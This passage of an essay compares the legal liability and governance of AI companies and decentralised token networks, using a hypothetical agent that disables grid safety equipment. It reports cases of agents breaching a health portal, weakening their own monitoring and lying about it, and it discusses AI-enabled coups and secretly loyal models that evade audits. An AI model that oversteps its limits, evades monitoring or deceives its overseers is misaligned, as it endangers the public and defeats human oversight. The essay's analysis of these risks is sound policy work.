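Suppose a power company hires an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with little supervision, to schedule repairs on a regional grid. To finish sooner, the agent switches off safety equipment it was told to leave alone. The grid fails in January and takes three weeks to restart. The blackout kills 20,000 people and causes $200 billion in damage. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 experts, counted financial losses above $100 billion as catastrophic.

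In one version of the story, a single AI company runs the agent. In the other, it runs on a network of 1,000 machines owned by strangers. Token holders voted to accept jobs from power companies, validators checked the work, and a foundation wrote most of the software.

### How companies answered in 2026

The AI company would be easy to identify because the power company would have a contract with it, but a full explanation could take longer. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Outsiders could not easily check whether the list was complete.

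In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody told the Australian government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". A delay that long could be disastrous if an agent were still inside a power grid's control system.

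On 20 October OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of them then falsely denied it. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that the company thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. An inquiry into the blackout might likewise establish what happened but not why.

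Regulators can legally require a company to disclose more than it volunteers. In October the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. The agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, CBS News reported. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

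The FTC could question both companies within months of opening its investigation because it knew who ran them and where to find them. A subpoena is not a finding that anyone broke the law, though, and the FTC was using its power over unfair or deceptive business practices, which covers only part of what makes AI dangerous.

### Duties in California and the European Union

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The Medicare breach probably did not have to be reported, because the requirement mainly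 covers deaths, injuries and models that deceive their developers in especially dangerous ways. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, while the blackout caused $200 billion in damage.

The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold. According to *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025), the Act presumes a model is powerful enough to pose a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue, or $1.5 billion for a company that takes in $50 billion.

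Covenant-72B is the largest model that strangers have trained together over the internet. Its training used a twentieth of the compute set as the regulatory threshold in Europe and a two-hundredth of that set in California. A larger run could cross both thresholds, but regulators would then have to decide which participant was the developer.

Fines go to governments, so victims would have to sue for compensation. The EU abandoned a proposed directive on AI liability in early 2025, although its revised product liability rules cover software sold after 9 December 2026. American victims would probably claim negligence. Kierans and colleagues point out that American courts ask what precautions were reasonable, not just what was customary. In 1932 a court faulted a tugboat's owners for not providing a working radio, even though few tugs had one, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo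 lost. An AI company that skipped a cheap safety test could lose for the same reason, even if all its rivals had skipped it.

### What happens when someone sues a DAO

If a network had run the agent, the victims' lawyers would need to find somebody to sue, and might start with the network's DAO. American courts have mostly rejected the argument that a DAO cannot be sued.

Ooki DAO ran an illegal trading platform, and no one appeared in court to defend it. In June 2023 a federal judge ruled that it was a "person" under commodity trading law and ordered it to pay $643,542, according to the CFTC (2023), the regulator that brought the case. In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (2023), the US District Court for the Northern District of California also ordered American web hosts and domain registrars to take down the DAO's trading pages once they received notice. The takedown order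 was effective against a website, but a similar order would not remove a model from 1,000 privately owned machines.

The judgment did not make any member personally liable, as Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* noted. The regulator had already held the founders responsible in a separate order, both for running the DAO's predecessor company and as members of the DAO.

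Lido DAO, which stakes its customers' cryptocurrency for a share of the rewards, did defend itself. Andrew Samuels bought about 130 Lido tokens, according to DL News, and sold them at a loss. He sued the DAO and four investment firms, arguing that the tokens were unregistered securities. In June 2024 the court accepted public postings as proper notice of the lawsuit and gave the DAO 14 days to respond. According to *Appoint Entity to Respond to Pending Class Action Litigation Against Lido DAO*, a proposal on Lido's forum, the DAO's members skipped their usual timetable and voted to pay a company called Dolphin CL up to 200,000 DAI, a token designed to be worth one dollar. Dolphin could ask the judge to dismiss the case but had no authority to represent Lido in anything else.

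In November 2024, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected Dolphin's argument that Lido was "just autonomous software that runs without human management". Davis Wright Tremaine's *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2025) explains that he relied on Samuels's allegations that Lido made decisions by vote, had a treasury and had hired more than 70 people. These allegations were enough to describe a general partnership, which is a business that people run together for profit, even if they never register it or call themselves partners. Three of the four investment firms that Samuels sued could be partners because they had allegedly taken part in running Lido or meant to. The judge dismissed the fourth, Robot Ventures, from the case because Samuels had not alleged that it took part.

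The ruling let the case continue without deciding whether anyone was liable. In September 2025, the court refused to move the case to private arbitration, according to *Key Crypto Class Action Trends And Rulings In 2025* (Donoho, 2025).

Partners are jointly and severally liable, so a victim can collect the entire debt from any one of them. A company's shareholders can normally lose only what they invested, so an active member of an unregistered DAO may stand to lose more in a lawsuit than a shareholder does. The case most like the blackout is *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, which was about carelessness. Proskauer's *DAO Deemed General Partnership in Negligence Suit over Crypto Hack* reports that in 2023, also before any trial, a California court let customers who had lost cryptocurrency in a phishing attack pursue alleged token holders as partners.

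Nobody knows how active a token holder must be to count as a partner. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, raises the question of why a right to vote would not be enough to make every holder a partner. If voting creates the risk of liability, cautious members can protect themselves by never voting. Even fewer people would then decide on dangerous jobs, in organisations that a few large holders often dominate already.

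### Can the authors of software be liable for what others do with it?

A network's developers might argue that they only wrote a program and other people ran it. Courts have considered this defence in cases about Tornado Cash, software that mixes many users' cryptocurrency to hide where it came from. In 2024, a Dutch court sentenced one of its developers, Alexey Pertsev, to 64 months in prison for facilitating $1.2 billion of money laundering, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Alexey Pertsev appeals conviction*. His lawyer was still discussing the appeal at a conference in 2026, as DeFi Education Fund's *Can Code Commit a Crime?* describes.

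In the United States, a jury convicted another developer, Roman Storm, in August 2025 of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business, but could not agree on two other charges. Mayer Brown's *The Tornado Cash Trial's Mixed Verdict* (2025) reports that Storm's lawyers compared the software to a hammer, which people can use lawfully or unlawfully, and said the developers had tried to block some users.

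Other American courts have ruled in favour of the users and developers of autonomous software. In November 2024 an appeals court sided with Tornado Cash users, holding that the government could not impose sanctions on programs that nobody could own or change. Pertsev's lawyer called the ruling relevant to his client's appeal, according to DL News' *Jailed dev Alexey Pertsev gets a boost from ‘relevant’ Tornado Cash ruling*. Donoho describes a 2025 appeal ruling that the developers of a decentralised exchange were not plausibly the sellers of the tokens that strangers traded on it. A developer can therefore be imprisoned for writing a program even if some laws don't apply to the program itself.

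The Clarity Act, a bill in the US Congress, would exempt people who write software, run a node or validate transactions from a money transmitter's legal duties, provided they do not control customers' money, according to BeInCrypto's *Lummis Says CLARITY Act Will End Crypto Developer Prosecution for Writing Code*. Sumsub (2026) reports that the bill failed a Senate procedural vote on 15 September 2026, with 49 of the 60 votes it needed, and had not become law by October. Even if it passes, the exemption concerns financial regulation and would not settle whether the developers of an AI network had been negligent.

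### Who might pay for the network's blackout

None of these cases involved an AI model that hurt people, so applying them to the blackout is partly guesswork. The likely defendants are:

| Possible defendant | Why a court might hold them liable | What they could say in defence |
|---|---|---|
| Token voters | They helped run the business and voted to accept jobs from power companies | They held few votes or took no part in the decision |
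| Validators | They took payment for approving the agent's work | They checked that the program ran correctly, not that it was safe |
| Hardware owners | They ran the agent for money | Each ran a small part and could not see the whole job |
| Developers | They built the system and could have foreseen the danger | They no longer controlled the software |
| The foundation | It maintained the software and may have held the keys to change it | It did not choose the job or run the agent |

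The foundation is the easiest party to find because it has an address, a bank account and named officers, but it would not automatically lose a lawsuit. In January 2026 a California appeal court upheld a ruling for the Dfinity Foundation in a suit brought by token buyers, according to an announcement by the foundation's lawyers, Cravath's *Dfinity’s Appellate Win Affirming Summary Judgment in Securities Class Action* (2026). Those buyers at least had an organisation to sue. Jacob Steeves's plan to dissolve Bittensor's foundation would make that network more decentralised but remove its most obvious defendant.

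### What public records reveal

Advocates reply that networks are easier to hold to account because their records are public. In the blackout, the record could show which account paid for the job, which machines accepted it, which validators approved it and how each account voted. By contrast, OpenAI never released a full report on its 2023 board crisis.

This would help investigators, but a blockchain identifies accounts rather than people. They would still have to connect each account to a name, perhaps through an exchange where its owner had bought tokens. Even then, an owner in an uncooperative country might stay out of reach.

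A record of transactions also reveals very little about what a model is doing. In the blackout, a cryptographic proof of the kind Allen and colleagues describe could show that the approved model gave the order to switch off the safety equipment. That would clear the hardware owners of tampering, but it would not show why the model gave the order or whether it would do so again.

The same limit applies to the information a model receives. An oracle, software that fetches outside data for a blockchain, can prove that a weather report came from a particular website but not that the report is accurate. If a broken sensor had sent the agent a false reading showing that the grid was safe, the blockchain would have recorded that reading exactly as it was sent.

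Some of these tools deliberately hide information. A trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a chip, can conceal the request, the program and the answer from everyone except the customer. This protects medical records and trade secrets, but it also means a hardware owner could truthfully say she did not know what her machine was doing.

A company also has trouble explaining its models, as OpenAI's October cases showed. But its engineers can rerun a model under different conditions, and a regulator can order them to. If the network used Long's design, in which nobody can assemble a complete copy of the model, investigators might need the cooperation of hundreds of owners just to reproduce what happened.

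### When the damage exceeds the money

Advocates can also point out that no company could pay for a catastrophe. Even if Anthropic spent none of the roughly $117 billion it expects to keep from its share sales, it could cover only 59% of the damage from the blackout. In early 2025, all of Bittensor's tokens together were worth about 1% of that damage, and the price of a network's tokens would probably collapse once people learned of the harm it had caused.

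A defendant who cannot pay for all the harm it might cause has too little reason to prevent it, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. Suppose the blackout has a 1% chance of happening each year, so the expected damage is $2 billion a year. A safety system that would prevent it for $1.5 billion a year is worth buying, but a company with $100 billion to lose expects to lose only $1 billion a year, so it saves money by going without. A network with $2 billion to lose expects to lose $20 million a year and would reject even a system that cost $30 million a year. Liability therefore gives the network only one-fiftieth of the company's incentive to prevent the blackout.

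Rich partners could narrow this gap. If a court held a large investment firm liable for a network's entire debt, the firm would have a strong reason to insist on safety. But a DAO can shield its members from this liability by registering as a limited liability company, which Davis Wright Tremaine notes is possible in Wyoming and Utah. Victims would then have a named defendant, but they could no longer collect from its members' own assets.

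Since 1957 the Price-Anderson Act has capped American nuclear operators' liability for an accident at the most insurance the industry can obtain. Kierans and colleagues write that the cap helps victims get paid quickly but doesn't limit the harm itself. They suggest that similar caps could encourage AI companies to adopt strict safety standards. If their security was inadequate, nuclear operators are also liable for harm that outsiders cause. Under such a rule, an AI company would be liable for harm a terrorist caused with a model that the company had failed to guard properly.

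Advocates of decentralised governance are right that companies could not repair a catastrophe. But an executive who can go to prison has a reason to be careful even if the company could never pay for all the damage, and the authorities already know who the executives are.

### Blame inside a company

Companies also spread blame among many people. After the blackout, the AI company might say the power company had given the agent too much access, while the power company might blame the agent. Inside the AI company, the engineers could say they followed the approved process, the executives could say they trusted the test results, and the directors could say they relied on the executives. The business judgment rule might protect the directors if shareholders sued them. Outsiders still cannot tell who at OpenAI decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

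Victims could sue the company without first working out who inside it was at fault, because a company is a legal person and is normally liable for what its employees do at work. It can pay the victims first and argue about fault afterwards. Victims of an unregistered network could not sue it in this way unless a court treated it as a partnership or some other kind of association.

The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave AI developers and governing bodies the most responsibility for dealing with AI's risks, and judged users and the public the most vulnerable. The researchers warn that even well-understood risks can persist when responsibility is spread too thinly. In the network's version of the blackout, no single hardware owner and few token holders could have changed the result by refusing. Courts in negligence cases usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the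 defendant's conduct, and almost everyone involved could truthfully say that it would have.

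## Concentrated power as a catastrophe in itself

The best reason to decentralise AI is the fear that a handful of people could gain power that nobody could ever take back. Slow votes and having no one to take to court might be worth accepting to prevent that. The danger doesn't depend on a model escaping human control, and it could be worse if AI did exactly what its owners wanted.

### Why rulers have needed other people

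Suppose a president loses an election and orders the army to keep her in office. Soldiers can refuse, officials can leak the plan, and workers can strike. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a small group seize power without these people's cooperation.

*Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes how AI might concentrate power. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon employs 1.5 million. Anyone who runs an organisation that large has to persuade its staff that what it does is at least acceptable. If AI systems did the work, there would be no staff to persuade, and the money now spent on wages would go to the systems' owners.

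If AI could do AI research, each generation of models would help build the next, and the developer that started first might gain a large and lasting lead. Companies already use some models they have not released, so the public might never get access to the best ones.

To take over a country, the group would also need control of its armed forces. A government could train military AI to obey the head of state rather than the law. A developer's leaders could make the AI secretly loyal to them while it seemed to work normally, and use it to build the same loyalty into later models. A group with far better hacking skills than anyone else could break into military systems and disable them or use them in a coup.

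A coup is harder to keep secret when it needs more people. As a rough calculation, if it needs 100 people and each has an independent 5% chance of exposing it, the chance that it stays secret is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If AI does most of the work and the coup needs only five people, the chance is 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

Nobody has seized a country this way, and 80,000 Hours acknowledges that the scale of the problem is highly uncertain. Mature democracies almost never have coups, and armed forces might be careful about what they let AI control. There is better evidence for secret loyalties. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) trained models of three sizes to have them. Auditors who could test the models only from outside usually missed the loyalty, and still did poorly when they knew whom the models served. Checking the training data, by contrast, reliably identified the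 examples that had planted the loyalty. The experiment is not evidence that anyone has put a secret loyalty in a model that people use.

Hadshar warned in an interview with the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi that a small elite could also take control gradually, without a coup. Governments now have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, who work and pay taxes. That reason would disappear if AI companies paid most of the taxes. In an invented scenario from 80,000 Hours, one company holds only three of the nine seats on a government council, but its executives never need to seize control openly because its AI drafts most of the proposals and filters what the other members see. The same thing could happen in a DAO if most members asked one company's AI how to vote.

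*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that showing power would be concentrated is not enough to establish a catastrophe, because a convincing account must also explain why people could not correct it. The coup argument does explain this. OpenAI's employees could overturn their board's decision in 2023 because the company needed them. If AI did their work, threatening to resign would have little effect, whether they were defending a chief executive or trying to stop one.

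### How advocates read the June order

Blockchain advocates saw a real example of concentrated power in June 2026, when the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of Fable and Mythos and the company withdrew both models from everyone. In *Is Decentralized AI About to Have a Moment?*, Jones (2026) reported that the token of a project meant to make such shutdowns impossible rose about 30% within twelve hours of the news. Jones called this sequence of events "the entire argument for decentralized AI".

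The price rise shows that traders expected demand for alternatives, or expected other traders to buy, but not that a network could have replaced Fable. Anthropic's other models stayed available, and Covenant-72B, which was trained on a network, was only about as good as a Meta model from 2023.

Legal scholars who were not promoting tokens were also worried. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* described how the government had effectively withdrawn a technology worldwide, without warning, through a secret letter. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explained that officials had probably used a type of letter that takes effect immediately and without public comment. They had previously used such letters to block chip sales to China. He found the legal basis plausible but doubted that using a model over the internet counts as an export. The government reportedly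 had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. Rozenshtein proposed that Congress set standards and a proper procedure, which would limit the government's power without decentralising the hardware.

Two weeks later, according to Tech Policy Press, the government dropped the licence requirement for Mythos, but only for organisations named in an annex to its letter and for certain foreign employees. This may matter more for concentrated power, because for a few days officials decided by list who could use one of the world's most capable models. Mythos was meant for defensive work, so this was hardly a power grab, but a government that wanted to give its allies an advantage could use the same procedure.

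Investors had made the case for networks in more general terms. *Bittensor on the Eve of the First Halving*, by the investment firm Grayscale, concluded that the growth of the AI industry increases the need for decentralised alternatives. It also announced that the firm had filed documents for a trust that would let its customers invest in Bittensor's token. Fortune (2025) reports that Barry Silbert, who launched Grayscale and heads Digital Currency Group, is betting on Bittensor too. These investors' support adds little to the evidence for the argument because they have a financial interest in it, though that interest doesn't make the argument wrong.

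### Does concentration make AI less safe?

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, accepts that advanced AI could help people make biological weapons but argues that "Safety is error correction". In Konwinski's view, medicine and aviation improved because many people could find mistakes and challenge them openly. If only the staff of a few companies can work on the best models, fewer people will notice their flaws.

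Konwinski's example is an Anthropic policy that could silently make the company's AI less helpful to users who seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed it after researchers complained. Konwinski objects that the company assumed the decision was its to make. The episode is clearer evidence for openness than for shared control, though, because outsiders got the policy changed once they knew about it.

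Mike Masnick, who runs the technology site Techdirt, is more concerned about governments. In The UnPopulist's *How the Internet Became a Tool for Domination and Control*, he recalls that Facebook helped Egyptian protesters organise in 2011. Fourteen years later its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, had a seat of honour at the inauguration of an American president whom Masnick considers contemptuous of democracy. Masnick argues that a chokepoint attracts everyone who could gain by controlling it, including companies that want money and governments that want obedience. The order to Anthropic, which came eight days after he summarised this argument in Techdirt's *Every Despot Needs A Chokepoint*, fits his prediction well.

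Masnick wants users to be able to leave a service and take their data with them, as they can on Bluesky, a social network where he sits on the board. That protects users from a bad supplier, but it would not protect a city from a pathogen that another customer had designed.

### Other ways to spread power

Neither Konwinski nor Masnick proposes that token holders should govern compute. There are at least five other ways to limit concentrated power over AI, and they compare roughly as follows:

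| Remedy | Would it restrain a dominant company? | Would it restrain a government? | Would it make misuse easier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival companies | Yes, while they stay close | Only if they are in different countries | Somewhat |
| Antitrust law | Mainly by stopping mergers | No | Hardly |
| Open-weight models | Partly | Yes, for copies already downloaded | Yes |
| Public compute | Partly | Only if several independent bodies control it | Depends on who gets access |
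| Checks inside companies | Yes, if management cannot remove them | Partly | No |
| Token-governed networks | Not at their present size | Partly | Yes, if anyone can join |

Rival companies can expose and resist one another, but competition might also push them to supply military AI before it is safe. Antitrust law could keep the companies separate. If OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to merge in November 2023, regulators could have challenged the deal. But American law does not generally punish a company for winning customers with a better product, so a developer that pulled ahead by automating its own research might not break the law.

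Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, already spread AI much more effectively than token networks do. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes Kimi K3, a Chinese model that came close to American frontier performance at a fraction of the cost. An order like the one in June could not delete the copies people had downloaded. But those people would still need chips to run the model, and someone would have to pay to train the next one.

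That developer might also stop sharing. In August 2026 Zuckerberg published Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, which presents a balance of power as the foundation of safety. Masnick (2026), in *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI*, agreed with much of it but did not trust Meta to deliver. Meta had promised to connect Threads, its rival to Twitter, to an open network, then largely stopped work on this as Threads grew more successful. Platformer observed that Zuckerberg's proposals closely matched Meta's commercial interests.

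Public compute would depend less on any company's strategy. Konwinski proposes a research commons, funded by public and philanthropic money, where scientists could work on frontier AI without joining a private laboratory. He admits its budget would not match those of the largest companies. An open letter from 77 firms also asked for wider access to compute for start-ups and researchers, according to PPC Land. A facility run by one government would offer little protection against that government. Hadshar suggests giving several branches of government the best AI, so that a legislature or a court, for example, would not have to rely on the executive's systems to check on the executive.

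Checks inside companies are the most direct defence against secret loyalties. A company could have independent staff inspect its training data and limit who can alter a model, without giving outsiders dangerous capabilities. But 80,000 Hours warns that powerful people might remove such checks when they became inconvenient.

A token network could publish its training data so that thousands of people could look for attempts to plant hidden loyalties in the model. The data would not reveal whether someone had sabotaged the training with false calculations. Even if their members voted fairly, token networks at their present size could not resist a frontier AI company.

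### Could someone buy or seize a network?

Fintech Blueprint valued Bittensor at $6 billion. Suppose the holders of a network worth that much voted on all its rules, and the owners of 30% of the tokens usually took part. If the other holders kept voting at that rate, a buyer could outvote them with just over 23% of all the tokens, since 30% of the remaining 77% is about 23%. At the original price, this would cost about $1.4 billion. Her purchases would push the price up, but Anthropic raised more than 80 times that sum by selling shares. Nobody could take over Anthropic by buying its ordinary shares.

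Fortune (2024) reported that three investment firms had bought hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Bittensor's token. The tokens gave the firms no direct control of the software, because three keyholders have that control. A government that wanted control might find it easier to threaten two of the keyholders than to buy tokens.

A government could also target the hardware. Covenant-72B had at most 20 participants at a time. If most of them had been in one country, its government could have stopped the run with a few orders, provided it could identify them. A network spread across many countries would be much harder to seize than a company with one headquarters. If a government took most of the machines, the members could copy the software and start again, as Steem's users did after its takeover, but they would need new chips.

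### When wider access makes the world safer

Measures that stop one group from seizing power can make it easier for many others to cause mass harm. 80,000 Hours itself lists, as one argument against working on concentrated power, that it might reduce other risks from AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a July 2026 post for the company that his greatest fear was an authoritarian government using AI to gain permanent military superiority. His second was misuse. He thought open-weight models could pose a greater risk of misuse than closed ones because nobody can withdraw them or easily monitor their use.

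Attempts to prevent misuse can also concentrate power. Amodei wants mandatory safety tests for the most capable models, open and closed. Techdirt (2026) objects that only the largest companies might be able to afford them. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports a similar complaint from David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration. Amodei answers that recent proposals would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. This exemption would protect small developers only until their models became powerful enough to need testing.

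The 77 firms argued in their letter that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". Techdirt agreed, noting that developers of open-source software often fix flaws quickly because so many people can look for them. Both sides have a commercial interest in the dispute. Nvidia, which organised the letter, sells chips to people who run open models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

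They may be right about different dangers. A programmer can fix a software flaw once and send the fix to millions of computers. Amodei fears that AI could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. A vaccine still has to be tested, manufactured and given to people.

An invented example shows how much the risk from wider access depends on defence. Suppose wider access would cut the chance of a permanent seizure of power over a decade from 5% to 1%, but would also give 10,000 groups a model that could help them attack with a pathogen, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of trying. Restricted access would prevent all these attacks. If defences stopped 90% of attempts, each group would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding, and the chance of at least one success would be 1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%.

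| Attempts that defences stop | Chance that at least one attack succeeds | Change in total risk from wider access |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.1% | Falls by 3.9 points |
| 99% | 1.0% | Falls by 3.0 points |
| 96% | 3.9% | Almost unchanged |
| 90% | 9.5% | Rises by 5.5 points |

Wider access is therefore safer in this example only if defences stop more than about 96% of attempts. If only 1,000 groups got the model, defences would need to stop 59%, so it matters a great deal whether a network can turn people away. The answer also depends on how bad each outcome is. If a permanent dictatorship were three times as bad as a successful attack, defences would need to stop 87% of attempts by the original 10,000 groups.

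The benefit of wider access is just as uncertain, because it depends on how decisive a small lead in AI would be. Sharing models a few months behind the frontier would protect citizens, courts and other countries if those models could help them detect and resist a coup. But if whoever had the lead could use those months to build an unbeatable advantage, sharing the models would do little to prevent a coup and would still increase the risk of a pandemic.

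## Spreading the power to act and spreading the power to block

"Distributed control" of AI could mean spreading the power to act, so that any of 50 laboratories may publish a dangerous model, or spreading the power to block, so that nobody may publish it until several laboratories agree. These arrangements have opposite effects on risk, even if the same laboratories take part in both.

Suppose each of the 50 laboratories holds a copy of a model that could help someone design a pathogen, and each has an independent 2% chance of wrongly concluding that the model is safe to publish. The chance that all 50 avoid this mistake is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 64%. That chance would be 2% if only one laboratory had the model, and 98% if 200 had it. In general, if n parties can each act alone, and each has an independent probability p of acting wrongly,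 the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A network that offers a job to one hardware owner after another works the same way. If each of 1,000 owners would refuse a dangerous job 99.9% of the time, the chance that at least one accepts it is still 63%.

### The unilateralist's curse

This can happen even if none of the laboratories is reckless. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes how well-meaning people can cause harm because any of them can act alone. In the paper's model, each party estimates how much good an action would do and goes ahead if its estimate is positive. The estimates scatter randomly around the true value. The outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate, not the average, and in a large group that estimate is likely to be too high.

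If an action is harmful by an amount equal to the typical error in these estimates (one standard deviation), a single party would mistake it for a good idea 16% of the time. With four parties, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%, and with 20 it is 97%. For example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in the nineteenth century. In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two, reportedly saying that they could do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

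People who know about the curse can correct for it by demanding stronger evidence before they act. In one version of the model, if only one party could act, it should go ahead whenever its estimate of the action's value is above zero. If two parties could act, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54 standard deviations, and if four could, above 1. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, therefore objects to treating the curse as affecting all groups, however their members reason. But this correction requires each party to know roughly how many others could act, which an anonymous hardware owner in an open network may not know.

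Another objection is that acting alone has often done good. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. Most of his colleagues with access to the documents would presumably have voted against releasing them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that people tend to bring up the curse when they want to stop someone else from acting. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than their failures. They also suggest that people used to defer too much to authority, so the curse may have offset that error. The objection is much weaker for engineered pathogens than for leaked documents.

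Groups can sometimes restrain themselves without any special technology. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms, and the pause held until a conference the next year produced safety guidelines. They belonged to an established profession, whereas in a network that anyone can join, nobody can even list everyone who would have to keep such a promise.

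### Requiring several parties to agree

Under threshold authorisation, an action needs the approval of at least k out of n named parties. For example, five parties might review the pathogen model, with three approvals needed before anyone can publish it. If each party independently has a 10% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous model, five times the laboratories' error rate, the chance that at least three do so is about 0.9%.

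A higher threshold makes it less likely that a dangerous model gets through but more likely that the group blocks a safe one. If each party also wrongly rejects safe models 10% of the time, the results are:

| Approvals needed | Chance of approving a dangerous model | Chance of blocking a safe model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
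| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring everyone's approval reverses the unilateralist's curse, because the most pessimistic party then decides. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution that all the others support. A rule that wrongly blocks 41% of safe releases might be worth having for a model that could kill millions, but it would be a terrible rule for approving a translation tool.

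All these figures depend on the parties making their mistakes independently, and three-of-five approval becomes much less reliable if they don't:

| What goes wrong | Chance that three of five approve a dangerous model |
|---|---|
| Nothing (all mistakes are independent) | 0.9% |
| A misleading report fools all five 5% of the time | 5.1% |
| Someone bribes one party | 5.2% |
| One honest but fallible person secretly holds three of the five votes | 10% |
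| Someone bribes two parties | 27% |

In the case of the misleading report, each party still errs 10% of the time overall, but half of those errors happen together. This danger is realistic, since OpenAI's directors relied on Sam Altman for much of what they knew in 2023, and five outside reviewers who read only a developer's own test results would be little better informed. False identities do even more damage, because a dishonest person with three votes could approve anything.

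Voters can also share an error because of how they were selected. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those able to act leaves out people who thought the project was a bad idea and never acquired the means. Members of a compute network have all spent money on AI hardware, so they probably view AI's risks more favourably than the public does.

### What an emergency stop needs

A group that cannot agree on whether to publish a model can usually wait, but waiting is dangerous if the model is already running and out of control. Suppose five parties share the power to stop it, and each has a 90% chance of being reached and agreeing in time. The stop succeeds 99% of the time if any three must agree, but only 59% of the time if all five must (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59), because one absence or refusal is then enough to prevent it.

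The group can avoid this problem by making permission to run expire. If the model needs fresh approval from all five parties every day, any one of them can stop it by refusing, without contacting the other four. But a single lost password would also stop it, even if nothing was wrong. Designs that spread the power to block therefore differ greatly depending on whether the system keeps running or shuts down when the parties fail to agree.

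### Weekly signatures from international bodies

In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, proposes a system he would turn to if legal liability were not enough to make AI safe. Industrial AI hardware would contain a trusted chip that let it keep running only if three major international bodies, at least one with no military ties, each signed a new permission every week. If any of them refused, all the hardware with this chip would stop when the current permission ran out.

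The signatures would apply to every device equally, so the signatories could not switch off one country's chips and spare another's, or exempt their own armies. This would protect the world from signatories who wanted to use the system to gain power. But they also could not stop one dangerous model without shutting down the AI in every hospital and bank that used the same kind of hardware, so they might hesitate until it was too late. A refusal to sign could take up to a week to take effect, whereas Anthropic withdrew Fable and Mythos within hours of the government's order in June 2026.

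The hardware could also shut down by accident. If each body failed to sign on time in 1% of weeks, perhaps because of a cyberattack or a strike, the chance of receiving all 156 signatures in a year would be 0.99¹⁵⁶, or about 21%, so there would probably be at least one accidental shutdown that year. Requiring only two of the three signatures would cut the yearly chance of an accidental shutdown to about 1.5%, but two bodies would then have to refuse to sign before the hardware shut down in a real emergency.

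Buterin wants to be able to cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for a year or two, to give people time to prepare. That would slow frontier training without ending it. With 1% of the compute that trained Grok 4, a developer could still train a model using 5 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations, ten times as many as Covenant-72B used. Covenant's participants used data-centre chips, which the scheme would presumably cover, but it would exempt consumer hardware, so a network of gaming computers could carry on.

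He calls both liability and the hardware pause "temporary stopgaps" in *d/acc*, because a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later. He wants to use the extra time to improve defences against cyberattacks, pandemics and manipulation.

### Chips that enforce shared rules

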